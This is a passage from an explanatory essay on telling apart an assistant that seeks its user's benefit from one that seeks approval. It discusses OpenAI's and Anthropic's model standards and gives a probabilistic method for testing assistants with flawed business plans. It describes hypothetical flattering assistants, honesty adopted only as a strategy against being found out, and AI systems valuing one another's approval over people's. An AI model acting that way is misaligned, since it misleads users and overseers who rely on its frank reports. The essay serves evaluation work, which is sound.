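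But the imagined owner has to be accurate, and Byrnes counts this among the unsolved problems. A person can't inspect every plan an AI system considers, so the system needs a learned substitute, which may drift away from the real person. The substitute may also be unable to evaluate a plan that involves physics the person has never heard of. One commenter on the post pointed out that nothing corrects imagined approval if it diverges from what is good. Another suspected that Alex's honesty may just be good long-term strategy, since Hugh would turn against him if he discovered the trick, and asked what would happen if AI systems came to care about one another's approval instead of ours. Byrnes says he doesn't know whether the idea leads to a safe design.

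### What the developers ask for

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish standards for how their models should behave, and neither asks for an assistant that aims to be liked. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version of the company's standards, organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

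Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation. OpenAI describes it as "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them", according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI treats a person's instructions as usually the clearest signal of what they value. Answering as asked is then a means to what the person values, much as thanks are only evidence of success for an assistant that wants the café to succeed. A request for a marketing calendar suggests that the owner wants more customers, but the attached plan shows that the café can't seat them. Under a new part of the Spec, models should use that sort of context. An assistant that wrote the calendar without mentioning the seating problem would follow the owner's instructions but ignore what the owner wants from them.

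Valuing human agency supports the same conclusion, because it means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. It also suggests that the assistant should stop arguing once an owner understands the risk and still wants to take it.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lists the company's aims, including protecting itself from legal and reputational harm. *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) says that benefiting humanity is OpenAI's goal, but that the company doesn't want its models to pursue it autonomously. It wants them to follow a chain of command made up of the Spec and the instructions of OpenAI, developers and users. Otherwise, OpenAI argues, the company would end up deciding what is moral for everybody.

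Anthropic's standard is based more on motive than OpenAI's, since its constitution for Claude asks for genuine care. OpenAI's list also includes care, but Newsroom America reports that care there means attending to the circumstances of the people affected, following social and professional norms, and doing reliable work. An observer can check most of that from a transcript.

The assistant that reviewed 200 sound plans in order to be liked could therefore satisfy nearly everything in OpenAI's description of care while falling short of Anthropic's. The contrast is smaller in practice, partly because OpenAI also wants its models to apply human values in unfamiliar situations, where wanting to be liked and wanting to help are more likely to lead to different actions. Anthropic also can't observe genuine care directly, so it too has to rely on conduct and whatever it can learn from the model's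 activations.

Either standard is more useful with examples that separate a good motive from a convenient one. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers, so they don't show what OpenAI wants in hard cases. An overdetermined example has the same weakness as a good café plan, because a model can get either one right for almost any reason.

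### Reporting a verdict

Saying only that an assistant "is aligned" leaves out most of what a reader needs. A useful report names the goal that the evidence favours, including whose approval or benefit is meant and when. It gives the domain, since an assistant may be frank about a user's business plan but soothing about their marriage. It also describes the test cases in which approval and benefit diverged, and lists the rival explanations that those cases did not rule out.

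Suppose a tester starts from even odds and tries four plans with unrelated flaws, after checking that owners prefer praise for each and would want the warning once informed. The assistant warns about three and praises the fourth. With the earlier likelihood ratios, the odds that it aims at benefit and not at the owner's immediate approval are

4.5³ / 8 ≈ 11 to 1

The assistant has a 92% chance of being aligned if its only possible goals are the owner's benefit and the owner's approval today. But it might instead want the owner's approval a year from now, which would make it just as likely to warn as an assistant that aims at benefit. If we start with a third of the probability on each of the three goals, the same four replies give 48% to benefit, 48% to approval next year and 4% to approval today. An assistant that wants approval next year isn't aligned by Christiano's definition, so the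 chance that this one is aligned drops to 48%.

The tester could report that the assistant probably isn't seeking the owner's immediate approval when it reviews business plans, but that four plans can't show whether it wants the owner to prosper or to be grateful later. A plan from the emigrating owner would be the next one to try.
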